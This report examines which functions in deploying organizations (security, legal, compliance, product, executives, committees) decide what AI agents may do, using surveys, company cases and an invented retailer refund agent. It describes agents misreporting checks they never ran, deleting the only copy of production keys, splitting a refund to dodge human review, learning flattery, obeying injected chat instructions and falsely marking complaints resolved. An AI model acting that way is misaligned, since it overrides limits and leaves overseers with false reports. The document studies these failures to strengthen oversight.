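# Who inside deploying organizations decides what AI systems may do

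## What is there to decide, and what counts as an alignment failure?

Companies and public bodies now use AI systems for work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, writing software and drafting reports. An organization that uses an AI system is a *deploying organization*, whether it built the system or bought it. Many of the newer systems are *AI agents*, which take actions through software tools, often over many steps. An agent can send an email, change a database record or pay out money itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to act on.

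Somebody in the organization has to decide what an AI system may do. Several departments usually share that work, and it is often unclear which department is responsible for what. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for managing AI responsibly and concluded that it remains unclear who in an organization should use which tool, and when. Agents make this vagueness a bigger problem. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites the consulting firm McKinsey for the view that giving software agency transfers decision rights to it. When a shop lets an agent grant refunds, the software makes a judgment that a clerk used to make, and somebody has to have allowed this and set the terms.

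### Eight decisions

"What may the AI do?" is too broad a question to assign to one person because it involves at least eight decisions, which arise at different times and require different knowledge. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes most of them under other names.

1. Whether to adopt a system at all. A fixed, rule-based workflow serves some tasks better than an agent does.
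2. Which model to use, and from which supplier. A bought agent may leave the buyer with little view of how it works or what it does with data.
3. Which uses to allow. The same model can summarize meetings or move money, and an error costs far more when it moves money.
4. Which data and tools the system may reach. Each technical grant of this kind is a *permission*, and IMDA recommends giving an agent only the minimum its task requires.
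5. How to instruct the system: its role, its tone, its priorities, and how far it may use its own judgment.
6. When it goes live, and for whom. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff first, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.
7. Which single actions need a person's approval. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests into *risk tiers*, classes that set how much review each request gets. Its agent handles password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval to correct a data mapping, and may not touch production deployments.
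8. When to change the system or stop it. A new model version, a new tool or a reworded instruction can each alter how an agent behaves. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes of wording and a full one for a new model.

Permissions set stronger limits on an agent than instructions do. An engineer who wants to keep an agent out of a customer database can instruct it to stay out or withhold permission to access it. The instruction works only as long as the agent follows it, while withholding permission works regardless. This is why IMDA prefers the second kind of limit, especially for higher-risk actions.

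Published help with several of these decisions is limited. Kuehnert and colleagues found that only 36.3% of the tools they reviewed came with evidence that their makers had checked them for usability or effectiveness. Of those, 59.8% address building a statistical model, while 17.1% address whether an AI system is worth having, 23.2% deployment and 26.8% monitoring. A company that buys its model doesn't have to build one, but it still has to decide whether to adopt the system, when to launch it and what to monitor afterwards.

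### The functions and their tasks

A *function* is a standing part of an organization with its own task. Security protects systems and data from attackers and tests the defenses by simulating attacks. Legal interprets laws and contracts and estimates liability. Privacy staff judge whether the organization may use personal data for a given purpose. Compliance checks that the organization follows the law and its own policies. Risk management estimates what could go wrong and whether the loss would be tolerable. Product and engineering teams work out what the system should do for its users, build or configure it, test it and monitor how it performs. Executives set the goals and the permitted uses. The board sets how much risk the organization will take and oversees the executives. Internal audit examines whether all of this works and reports to the board.

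The Three Lines Model, from a professional association called the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is a widely used account of how these functions fit together. The first line is the people who deliver products and services. The second is specialists, such as compliance and security staff, who support and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. A new version replaced the older text on July 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that it keeps the core structure. Under the older text, the first line remains responsible for managing a risk even where specialists advise on it, so a product team cannot pass the risk of its agent to compliance by asking for a review. Internal audit makes no management decisions, in order to stay independent, so it cannot hold any of the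 eight.

IMDA's own, simpler outline of responsibilities lists four groups (leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users), with no separate entry for legal, privacy and compliance staff. Most large organizations have such staff, and each group tends to keep its own records. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, warns that enterprise-wide risks become harder to detect when information stays inside each function. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort to integrate their work.

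### Deciding, stopping and answering for the result

Having a say in a decision can mean different things. A *decision right* is the recognized power to settle a question. A *veto* is the power to stop a proposal without the power to approve it alone. For example, a privacy officer's power to block a data connection does not include the power to order one. *Consultation* is the right to be heard before a decision is made, though the decider may reject the advice. *Accountability* means having to answer for the result, whether or not one made the decision. *Practical control* is the ability to make something happen, with or without recognized authority, as when an engineer can edit an agent's settings.

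An organization may deliberately assign these to different people. IMDA describes an agent system at the accounting firm PwC Singapore that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for the system's responsible use. An internal unit called AI Factory selects the model, designs the prompts and configures the tools. The technology risk team advises on controls, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The use case owner therefore does not choose the model, and depends on AI Factory to notice when it changes.

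*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) summarizes classical theories of the firm as holding that authority should follow information, incentives and expertise. With AI, one person seldom has all three. An engineer may know how the model behaves, and a head of customer service may know what a bad refund costs, but both may be unfamiliar with what consumer law requires.

Practical control is the easiest of these to overlook. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes organizations that rigorously document and audit their human approval chains but leave agent configuration to vendor defaults and individual engineers' choices. It argues that these organizations have not reduced their governance exposure. Accountability can also be lacking. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals said that departments did not want responsibility for AI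 compliance and thought another department should handle it.

### A refund agent

In this invented example, an online retailer buys a model from an AI developer and uses it to build an agent that answers customers by chat, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $100 on its own. An employee has to approve larger refunds. Managers judge the agent by how fast it closes complaints and by customer ratings. The table shows one plausible way to divide the eight decisions.

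| Decision | What it means at the retailer | Who might settle it | Who else might have a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Let an agent take over part of customer service | Chief executive | Board (oversight), finance (consultation) |
| Model | Choose the supplier and the version | Head of engineering | Security and legal (veto over the contract) |
| Uses | Order questions and refunds, but no credit offers | Head of customer service | Legal and compliance (veto) |
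| Data and tools | Order history and the refund tool, but no card numbers | Engineering | Privacy and security (veto) |
| Instructions | Tone, refund policy, how to treat an angry customer | Product manager | Legal (consultation) |
| Going live | Start with one customer in twenty | Product manager | Risk management (veto) |
| Approval of single actions | Send refunds above $100 to an employee | Head of customer service | Finance (consultation), the engineer who enters the limit (practical control) |
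| Change or stop | Accept a new model version, raise the limit, switch the agent off | Product manager for changes; for a stop, perhaps nobody by name | On-call engineer (practical control) |

Several people help set and apply the $100 limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the board or a governance council to set the value above which someone reviews an action, and function owners to turn that value into policy. For refunds of this size, a board would more likely cap total losses and let customer service set the limit on each refund. An engineer then enters that limit either in the refund tool, which rejects anything larger, or only in the agent's instructions, where it holds as long as the agent follows them.

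The last row, *stop authority*, is the weakest. It requires both the recognized power and the technical means to halt a running AI system. An on-call engineer at three in the morning has the means but may doubt whether anyone would back a decision to switch off customer service during a sale.

### What counts as an alignment-relevant failure

An *alignment-relevant failure* occurs when an AI system acts against what its operators or users intended. It can happen without an attacker and without breaking any written rule. Four incidents at the retailer show how it differs from related problems.

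Suppose a retailer's refund agent is involved in four failures, of which only the last is clearly an alignment-relevant failure. First, a fraudster hides instructions in a chat message, and the agent pays the fraudster. This is a security breach, and it would not have happened without the attacker. Second, managers tell the agent to refuse refunds that consumer law guarantees, and it refuses them. The company has broken the law, but the agent did what its operators intended. Third, a programmer's mistake makes the refund tool pay every refund twice. This is an ordinary bug that an engineer can reproduce, trace to the faulty line and correct. Fourth, a customer demands $180, and the agent, which has been told to settle complaints quickly, pays two refunds of $90. Nobody attacked the agent, and the tool ran as its programmers wrote it. Each payment was under the retailer's limit, but the retailer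 set that limit so that an employee would review cases like this one.

Real cases are harder to classify. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper about severe harms. In misuse, a user deliberately directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and in a mistake it causes harm without knowing. They count a learned, instinct-like bias as "knowing", and they say that the areas overlap. A retailer would find it hard to test for knowledge, since its records show two payments of $90 but not what the model knew. The definition used here drops that test and uses the intentions of operators and users instead of the developer's. It therefore includes some honest misreadings of an instruction, which Shah and colleagues would probably call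 mistakes.

A definition can also be too wide to be useful. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it performs a task with traits that differ from the ones workers would have preferred. By that standard, 378 of the 482 task occurrences it examined involved misalignment. A category that covers nearly four fifths of the cases does little to help a company decide who should deal with which.

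The line between alignment and security is the most blurred. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) discusses an agent that is authorized to fix a storage overflow and deletes the production database. The paper calls this capability misuse if the agent was still trying to free space, and task drift if destruction had become its goal. The command and the damage are the same in both cases, and neither label requires an attacker, though the paper treats both as security matters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, instead classifies incidents by the use that led to the harm. It separates errors, bias and bad design in ordinary use from misuse, which can occur even if the system worked as designed. This distinguishes the fraudster from the other three incidents at the retailer, but groups the double payment with the split refund.

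An alignment-relevant failure can also break the law. If the agent promises a customer a refund and never pays it, the retailer may have a legal problem that nobody there intended. Bad instructions make these failures harder to distinguish from bugs. If a manager writes "always satisfy the customer" and the agent refunds everyone, the problem is a poor instruction even though the code has no errors.

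### Three plain cases

Agents sometimes report a check that they never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. Inventing a check seems to be rarer than overstating the results of real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 13 misstated which actions the agent had taken, or when, while 235 overstated what real work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." In a separate sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. At the retailer, the agent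 might note that it had confirmed the return of a parcel when it had not looked. An employee who later reviewed the refund would read the note and believe that the return had been checked.

An agent can also go beyond what it was authorized to do while completing a task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, and one was the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys. Three of the four products tested deleted that copy. The request was harmless and the agents were capable of doing it properly, so Qu and colleagues treat this as an authorization failure, because nobody had said the file was off limits and the agents inferred the boundary wrongly. When the prompt stated the boundary, one of the products, Claude Code, stopped overstepping in the paired tests. Agents can overstep in the data they read,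 too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a user's bank activity to help budget a trip, which is useful but which the user never authorized. The retailer's split refund is another case of overstepping, though it also resembles what *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls deceptive optimization, in which an agent appears to succeed without achieving the underlying objective.

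Flattery is harder to see. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like. If users rate flattering answers higher, training makes flattery more likely, although no one asked for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that learned in this way to respond so positively that it encouraged dangerous ideas and reinforced paranoid and suicidal thoughts. A retailer can produce a milder form without training anything, if its product team keeps adjusting the agent's instructions to earn better ratings. The agent then tells customers their complaints are justified, regardless of the order record.

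Ratings go up, so the product manager who watches them sees an improvement. Security finds no intruder, and legal may find no violation. Flattery also does not fit well under any of IMDA's five types of harmful outcome, which are erroneous actions, unauthorized actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. An *unowned failure* is a kind of failure that no function has the job of looking for, judging or stopping. Flattery would very likely be one at this retailer.

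## Who is formally in charge?

Most organizations that use AI can name somebody who is responsible for it. In surveys from 2024 to 2026, the most common answer was information security, privacy, the head of IT or the board, depending on the survey. The answers vary partly because "responsible for AI" can mean several things, such as buying a system, writing the policy for its use, or taking the blame when it fails.

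### Which function is responsible?

*AI governance* usually means the rules, reviews and roles through which an organization controls its use of AI. The most recent breakdown of who is responsible for it comes from a survey that McKinsey runs with the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). About 500 organizations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were directly responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment, or had expertise in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) published the breakdown and notes that no responses came from China. Neither report gives the exact wording of the question, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) paraphrased it as which department has primary oversight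 of AI governance. The survey for that edition, from 2024, had 759 respondents.

| Function with primary responsibility | 2024 | December 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security (including fraud and privacy) | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
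| Internal audit and ethics | 4% | 5% |
| No function | 9% | 5% |
| Customer care | 2% | 1% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |

No single function has a share as high as 25%. Between the two surveys, responsibility shifted from the people who build AI systems toward those who set rules for them. The combined share for data and analytics and for engineering fell from 27% to 21%, while the combined share for risk and compliance and for AI-specific roles rose from 27% to 36%.

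In random samples of this size, the three-point rise for AI-specific roles could easily be due to chance, but the six-point rise for risk and compliance probably could not. The mix of respondents may also have changed. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier group as leaders in legal, data and AI, engineering, risk, finance and other roles, which sounds broader than the later group. An organization with nobody in charge of AI is less likely to employ someone who qualifies for the later survey, so the 5% with no responsible function is probably an underestimate. The AI Index's chart shows the share for AI-specific governance roles rising from 14% to 17%, although its summary says these roles "grew 17%" in 2025.

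These figures concern AI governance as a whole. In the same survey, 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but the breakdown does not show which function deals with that risk.

The functions rank quite differently in an older survey, published in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded in spring 2024. Privacy had primary responsibility in 22% of their organizations, legal and compliance also in 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6%, and security in only 5%.

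Security therefore comes first in one survey and near the bottom of the other, mostly because the two surveys define their categories differently. The AI Index counts privacy as part of information security, at 21%, and the IAPP's separate figures for privacy and security add up to 27%. Legal, risk, compliance, ethics and audit together account for 30% in the AI Index, and the IAPP's two legal, compliance and ethics categories account for 28%. Technical and data departments account for 21% in one survey and 27% in the other.

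The remaining discrepancy is between McKinsey's 17% with AI-specific roles and the IAPP report, which found very few organizations with a separate department for AI governance. The surveys' different dates explain little of it, because McKinsey's figure was already 14% in 2024. More likely, an AI governance manager in the legal department counts as an AI-specific role in McKinsey's survey and as legal in the IAPP's.

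The IAPP also draws on its own professional community. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan, who heads the IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged that asking privacy professionals introduces "a little bias". The same article says privacy has primary responsibility at 67% of companies, but this is probably a misreading of the IAPP report. In the report, among respondents whose privacy function was in charge, 67% felt confident of complying with the EU's AI Act.

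The IAPP surveyed its members again from April to June 2025 and received more than 600 responses. In the public summary of *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) warn that handling privacy, security and AI separately may not suit risks that cross all three. The summary has no new figures on which function is in charge.

### Buying a system and taking the blame

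Schellman (2026), a firm that audits and certifies companies' security and AI practices, commissioned a survey of 525 US professionals involved in AI governance. The research company Researchscape ran the survey from April 13 to May 11, 2026. All respondents worked at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue. The results are unweighted.

Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that the chief information officer (CIO) or head of IT decides on buying and adopting AI in 42% of organizations, a chief data officer or AI officer in 16%, and the chief executive in 10%. Asked who is ultimately accountable if AI creates risk or something goes wrong, 37% of respondents named the CIO.

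Schellman argues that in most of these organizations the same executive buys the system and answers for the result, and that this is dangerous. An executive who chose a system has a motive to rate its risk as low, and no second function can object. The 42% and the 37% don't establish this overlap, since in principle they could come from entirely different organizations. A CIO who expects the blame for a bad purchase also has a reason to be careful before making it. The temptation to play down a problem comes mostly after the purchase, when reporting the problem means admitting a mistake.

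Schellman's remedy is to keep one accountable leader who consults security, legal, compliance and other functions. The CIO would be better informed, but no one else could stop the purchase, which was the weakness Schellman had identified.

When people are asked about blame, they tend to name someone higher up the organization. For *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), the professional association ISACA asked more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology who bears ultimate responsibility. The board or executives were named by 28%, the CIO or chief technology officer by 18%, and the chief information security officer by 13%, while 20% did not know. Many respondents may have no part in AI governance, so this 20% is compatible with McKinsey's 5%. Their organizations may have an owner they could not name,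 which is still a problem if one of them is the first to notice an agent misbehaving.

Survey results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. Board Agenda reports on a different McKinsey survey, with 1,491 participants, in which 28% of respondents at organizations that use AI said their chief executive oversees AI governance. The AI Index's breakdown has no entry for the chief executive, so a respondent at a company where the chief executive oversees AI governance would have had to name a function or choose "other", "unknown" or no function. In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 625 chief executives and board members, 47% of the chief executives said they lead AI implementation themselves, but only 39% of the board members agreed.

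At the retailer with the refund agent, the head of engineering chose the model, the head of customer service decided what it would be used for, and the chief executive approved the project and would face the press if it went badly. Three employees asked who is in charge could each name a different one of these executives and be correct, but their answers would not show who may raise the $100 limit.

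The sponsors also stand to gain if readers conclude that current arrangements fall short, because McKinsey advises companies on AI, Credo AI sells governance software and Schellman sells audits. This is a reason to trust their counts of who holds which role more than their descriptions of a "gap".

### Why boards and executives see ownership differently

In February and March 2026, Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises companies on executive pay and leadership, asked 108 executives and board members which factors matter most for being ready to deploy AI. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* that 45% of board members ranked clear executive ownership and decision rights in the top three, but only 22% of top executives did. The executives were more concerned with data quality, infrastructure and security, which 49% of them ranked in the top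 three, compared with 18% of board members.

Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey, explained the executives' view to Gerut. They worry less about who owns AI because technology, finance, legal and the business units each handle a part of it, so shared responsibility describes how the work gets done. Board members see the company from outside and hear about AI from the chief executive and a few others, so shared responsibility looks to them as if nobody is in charge.

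A single "owner of AI" at the retailer would know less about refunds than the head of customer service and less about permissions than the engineers. But after the agent split the $180 refund, each department could truthfully report that its own part had worked. Someone has to be responsible for how the parts work together, and the retailer can name that person while leaving each part with the people who understand it.

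The numbers are weak. Pearl Meyer's *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (2026) reports that only 11 board members took part, so the 45% is five people. Even if those 11 were a random sample, the true share among directors could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 77%, which includes the executives' 22%.

The executives' disagreement with one another may be more informative. Asked who is accountable for AI strategy, 32% said the top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the top, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal. Gerut contrasts this with the 90% of board members who placed responsibility with the top executives and their direct reports. The comparable figure for executives would be 54% (32% plus 22%), so the gap between the two groups is smaller than the four separate answers suggest, but still large.

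Pearl Meyer ran a second survey, with 116 respondents, in May and June 2026. *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (2026) concludes that organizations' plans for AI are advancing faster than their senior teams are improving at working together and making decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that the executives closest to putting AI into practice were the least convinced that anyone clearly owned the decisions and results, while people further away were more likely to think the matter settled. This makes the earlier 22% hard to read as a sign that executives had already sorted out ownership.

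### How organizations divide the authority

*The rise of AI accountability*, a July 2026 review by the British standards and certification body BSI, describes four ways a company can assign responsibility for AI. It can appoint a chief AI officer, add AI to an existing executive's duties, share authority through a body such as a governance council, or leave ownership with its business units. BSI found little evidence that any of these consistently does better than the others or is best at preventing failures.

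Organizations seem to assign responsibility for AI mainly to whoever already has influence. According to BSI, AI tends to stay with the CIO where the CIO is strong, and with a chief data and AI officer where the data teams are strong. Similarly, in the IAPP report's case studies, privacy and legal departments built the first AI rules and then became responsible for AI governance. At the staffing company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of more advanced AI in 2018 and still runs AI governance. A department may therefore be formally in charge because it was early or powerful, which doesn't guarantee that it knows how AI systems go wrong.

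#### A single executive

Making one existing executive responsible for AI is simple, and everybody knows whom to ask. In a 2025 survey that BSI cites, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. More often the person responsible is below the chief executive, so the reporting line matters. In the IAPP's survey, the most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel (the head of legal) in 23% of organizations, to the chief executive in 17% and to the CIO in 14%.

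Reporting lines depend on which function is in charge. Where legal and compliance has primary responsibility, 56% report to the general counsel, and where IT has it, 43% report to the CIO. The choice of function also influences which executive hears about a problem first. A general counsel may well ask about liability, and a CIO about whether the system can stay online.

#### A chief AI officer

A chief AI officer is an executive who works mainly on AI. BSI names HSBC and Deloitte's UK firm among the companies that appointed one in 2026. It reports that companies typically create the role to drive AI strategy, speed up adoption, direct implementation and manage budgets. A chief AI officer will usually know more about AI than a CIO with many other duties. However, an executive whose success depends on adoption is a poor choice as the only person who can refuse it.

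In BCG's survey, fewer than 10% of chief executives and board members thought a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy. Some companies combine responsibility for AI with other functions. The drug maker Moderna, for example, put AI under a chief people and digital technology officer, who runs both human resources and IT.

#### A committee with risk tiers

An *AI governance committee* brings together people from several departments to review or approve AI uses. In the IAPP's survey, 39% of organizations had one in spring 2024, counting committees that discuss AI among other topics. Among organizations that already used AI for purposes such as data analysis or customer service, about half had one. Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy duties in 12 markets and found that only 23% of organizations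 lacked a dedicated committee. Committees have probably become more common, but the two samples are too different to show by how much. Only 12% of Cisco's respondents described their committees as mature and proactive.

A committee of senior people cannot study every proposal, and it has few staff to prepare its work. In the IAPP's survey, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. Organizations can reduce the committee's workload by using risk tiers. Someone sorts each proposal by how much harm it could do, and only those in the upper tier go to the committee.

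Boston Consulting Group, the subject of an IAPP case study, makes an initial risk assessment before a project starts and a full one when it goes ahead. Its high-risk tier covers uses the law defines as high-risk and others the company added, such as systems that may involve children. The chief AI ethics officer and a Responsible AI Council of senior executives oversee the process, and high-risk cases get review and guidance. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection, legal and risk record the safeguards they want in a shared tool. The project team must build these in, so the specialists have more power than a right to comment. The case study does not mention who could cancel a project outright.

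A tier's accuracy depends on the information available when somebody assigns it. The refund agent would probably fall into a middle or low tier because it handles small payments, sees no card numbers and does not deal with children. The proposal would not show that the agent might split a refund to avoid a review. Boston Consulting Group partly addresses this problem by adding risks to the record as they come up during development. An organization that sorts proposals only once would miss these risks.

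#### A central team with local owners

Some companies have a central office write the rules and place trained people in each business area to apply them. At TELUS, a Canadian communications company, this office is the Data & Trust Office. Executives appoint "data stewards" in every area. The stewards get special training and help colleagues submit AI impact assessments. Employees from anywhere in the company can also join a "Purple Team" that tests AI systems for weaknesses before release.

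A local steward knows the work and is likely to hear about a project early, but may find it hard to be independent. For example, a steward in customer service who finds fault with the refund agent is criticizing a project that their own managers want. The steward can only advise unless they can take the objection to the central office and that office can stop the launch.

#### The three lines model

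The three lines model fits all of these arrangements because it sorts functions by their relationship to a risk. At the retailer, customer service and engineering would be the first line. Compliance, risk management and security would be the second, and internal audit would be the third.

Two of the survey results fit the model badly. In the AI Index, information security is the most common holder of primary responsibility, but it belongs to the second line. This is consistent with the model if "primary responsibility" means writing the policy, but not if a product team takes it to mean that security now owns the risk of the team's agent, because the model leaves that risk with the team. The other result is the 5% of organizations that chose internal audit and ethics. The category mixes the two, but an audit department that ran AI governance would later have to audit its own decisions.

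The model also leaves the second line's authority undefined. The second line is supposed to challenge the first, which can mean anything from asking a hard question to blocking a launch. Each organization has to decide whether its second line can veto decisions, which ones, and who resolves a deadlock.

### One proposal at Mastercard

Mastercard combines several of these arrangements. Its privacy and data strategy teams worked together on AI for almost five years, and in 2022 the company merged them into one central program. The core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. The IAPP report's account is based on information from the company, so it describes the process as designed.

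Suppose a product team at Mastercard wants an agent with access to transaction records to answer merchants' questions about disputed payments. The proposal is invented, but this example follows Mastercard's actual steps.

1. **Screening.** The proposal enters the AI risk assessment and mitigation process, which covers every department. The core team screens it under company policy and concentrates on uses that involve personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. This agent would read personal information, so it would get a closer look. The core team decides how much attention the proposal receives. The case study mentions no power to reject it here.
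2. **Expert advice.** The core team brings in specialists according to the risks it has found, such as a security expert for the access to records or an intellectual property lawyer for a question about ownership. They advise. Security might still be able to block the data connection under its ordinary authority over company systems, but that power would come from outside the AI process.
3. **Review by the council.** Anything potentially high-risk goes to the AI and Data Council, whose members are senior leaders from a variety of functions. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer chair it together. The council reviews the proposal, and the case study does not specify whether it votes, approves or vetoes.
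4. **Measures to reduce the risk.** The core team and the council advise the product team on the concrete actions needed, for example removing card numbers from the records that the agent can see. The word "needed" suggests that the product team has little choice, yet the formal relationship is still advice.

It is clear who advises at each step, but not who can refuse. In practice, a council of senior leaders can very likely stop a project, because few product managers would launch against its wishes. The missing rule would matter in a closer dispute. For example, the product team might accept every measure except one, insisting that the agent be able to issue small credits to merchants. The chief privacy officer might object while the chief AI and data officer supports the team. The published account does not indicate whose view would prevail.

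A proposal needs to go to the council only if the core team considers it potentially high-risk. For most proposals, the people who assign the tier in this first step may therefore be making the decisive judgment, even if nobody calls it an approval.

### Randstad and IBM

Randstad separates deciding from advising more clearly. It is a recruitment company, and the EU's AI Act treats the use of AI in recruitment as high-risk. The company has no independent AI governance function. A working group in the joint legal and data protection department handles daily matters and works closely with the data ethics staff. An AI steering committee sets the strategic direction, makes the key decisions about AI use and confirms changes to the AI policy. The committee also looks specifically at uses that cross borders, where laws and cultural expectations differ.

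Randstad also has a separate Data Ethics Advisory Board, which examines ethical questions at the steering committee's request or on its own initiative. The company keeps the two bodies separate so that each can focus on its own mission and act quickly. If Randstad considered an agent that ranks job applicants in several countries, the advisory board could object, but the steering committee would decide. The committee could presumably refuse the agent, since it has the right to make key decisions. The advisory board has no stated veto, so its influence depends on whether the committee listens. It remains unclear which decisions count as "key" and which ones the working group may make alone.

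IBM places more of the work inside its business units, where compliance specialists help manage the assessments and controls for each new AI system, based on the risks identified. Its Chief Privacy Office became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, with a core team of project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance. An AI Ethics Board is responsible for governance and decisions on AI ethics policies and practices.

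A team at IBM with a new agent would therefore deal first with a local compliance specialist, who applies the ethics board's rules. This should be faster than sending every proposal to a council. The board has explicit power over policy, but its power over individual proposals is less explicit. The case study does not discuss whether a local specialist can refuse a proposal or how a disagreement would reach the board.

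All three companies built AI governance out of privacy or legal work, keeping both the staff and the tools. IBM extended a program it had originally made to track privacy assessments. The IAPP report describes this as common, with organizations adding questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. Such a form would quickly reveal that the refund agent reads customers' order histories, but it would reveal the agent's habit of splitting refunds only if someone had thought to add a question about what the agent does when a limit blocks it.

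## What does each function look for, and what does it miss?

Reviewers mostly find the problems their jobs train them to look for. A security engineer examining the retailer's refund agent looks for ways an attacker could get in, a lawyer looks for liability, and a product manager looks at whether customers are happier. All three can work carefully and still approve an agent that behaves in ways nobody intended, because none of them was checking for that.

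### Six functions and their blind spots

The table describes how six functions typically approach a system like the refund agent. Companies differ, and good specialists look beyond their job descriptions, but the measures in the last column strongly influence where people spend their time.

| Function | Main question | Usual evidence | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Could somebody break in, steal data or take over the agent? | Access logs, scans for weaknesses, simulated attacks | Few breaches, fast response |
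| Legal | Could someone sue or fine us, and would we lose? | Laws, contracts, terms of service, letters from lawyers and regulators | Few and cheap disputes |
| Privacy | May we use this personal data for this purpose? | Maps of data flows, impact assessments, the supplier's data terms | No unlawful use of data |
| Compliance | Did we follow the law and our own policies? | Policies, completed forms, samples of cases | Clean audits, assessments finished on time |
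| Product | Does the agent work, and do customers like it? | Usage figures, ratings, test results | Ratings, speed, launch dates |
| Executives | Does it earn or save enough to justify the risk? | Summaries, budgets, a few headline figures | Revenue, costs, progress on strategy |

**Security** staff usually assume an adversary, and their tools flag what an adversary would do, such as logging in from a strange place or downloading a whole database. An agent that misbehaves within its permissions does none of this. In the split refund case, the log shows only two valid payments from an authorized account. But security has a detailed record of what the agent did, which few other departments open, and could well notice an agent reading records unrelated to its task. It is much less likely to notice a failure that consists only of words, such as flattery.

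**Legal** staff work mainly with texts. They can check whether the agent's instructions are lawful, but the failures at issue here are departures from those instructions. Lawyers tend to hear about the agent's actual behavior only after somebody complains, and a customer who doesn't know the agent misled them won't complain. Lawyers may also discourage colleagues from speculating in writing about what could go wrong, because an opponent in court could obtain the document. This advice is sensible for a lawsuit, but it makes early signs of a problem harder to collect.

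**Privacy** staff often see a project early, because data protection law can require an assessment before the work starts. They would object if the agent could read card numbers, but would have no reason to object if it read only the permitted order history and then misled the customer about it.

**Compliance** compares behavior with rules, so it can miss an alignment-relevant failure that breaks none. The way it chooses samples can also exclude the failure. For example, a compliance officer checking whether an employee approved every refund above $100 might pull all such refunds, find an approval for each, and report that the control works perfectly. The sample would leave out a larger refund that was split into two payments, because neither payment was above $100.

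**Product** teams are closest to the agent's behavior. They can read conversations, rerun a case and change the instructions the same day. But they judge the agent by numbers, such as ratings, that it can raise in ways they did not intend. They will probably investigate a failure within days if it lowers the ratings, but they may build on a failure that raises them.

**Executives** can give up some speed or revenue for more caution across the whole company, which nobody below them can do. But they depend on summaries, and averages hide the unusual cases that would reveal a problem. For example, an agent reported to close 98% of complaints within an hour may be doing excellent work or closing complaints dishonestly.

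### A complaint that nobody resolved

Suppose the refund agent starts to mark complaints as resolved without resolving them. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent apologizes, says a refund is on its way and marks the complaint "resolved" without using the refund tool. Managers judge the agent by how fast it closes complaints, and this is the fastest way to close one.

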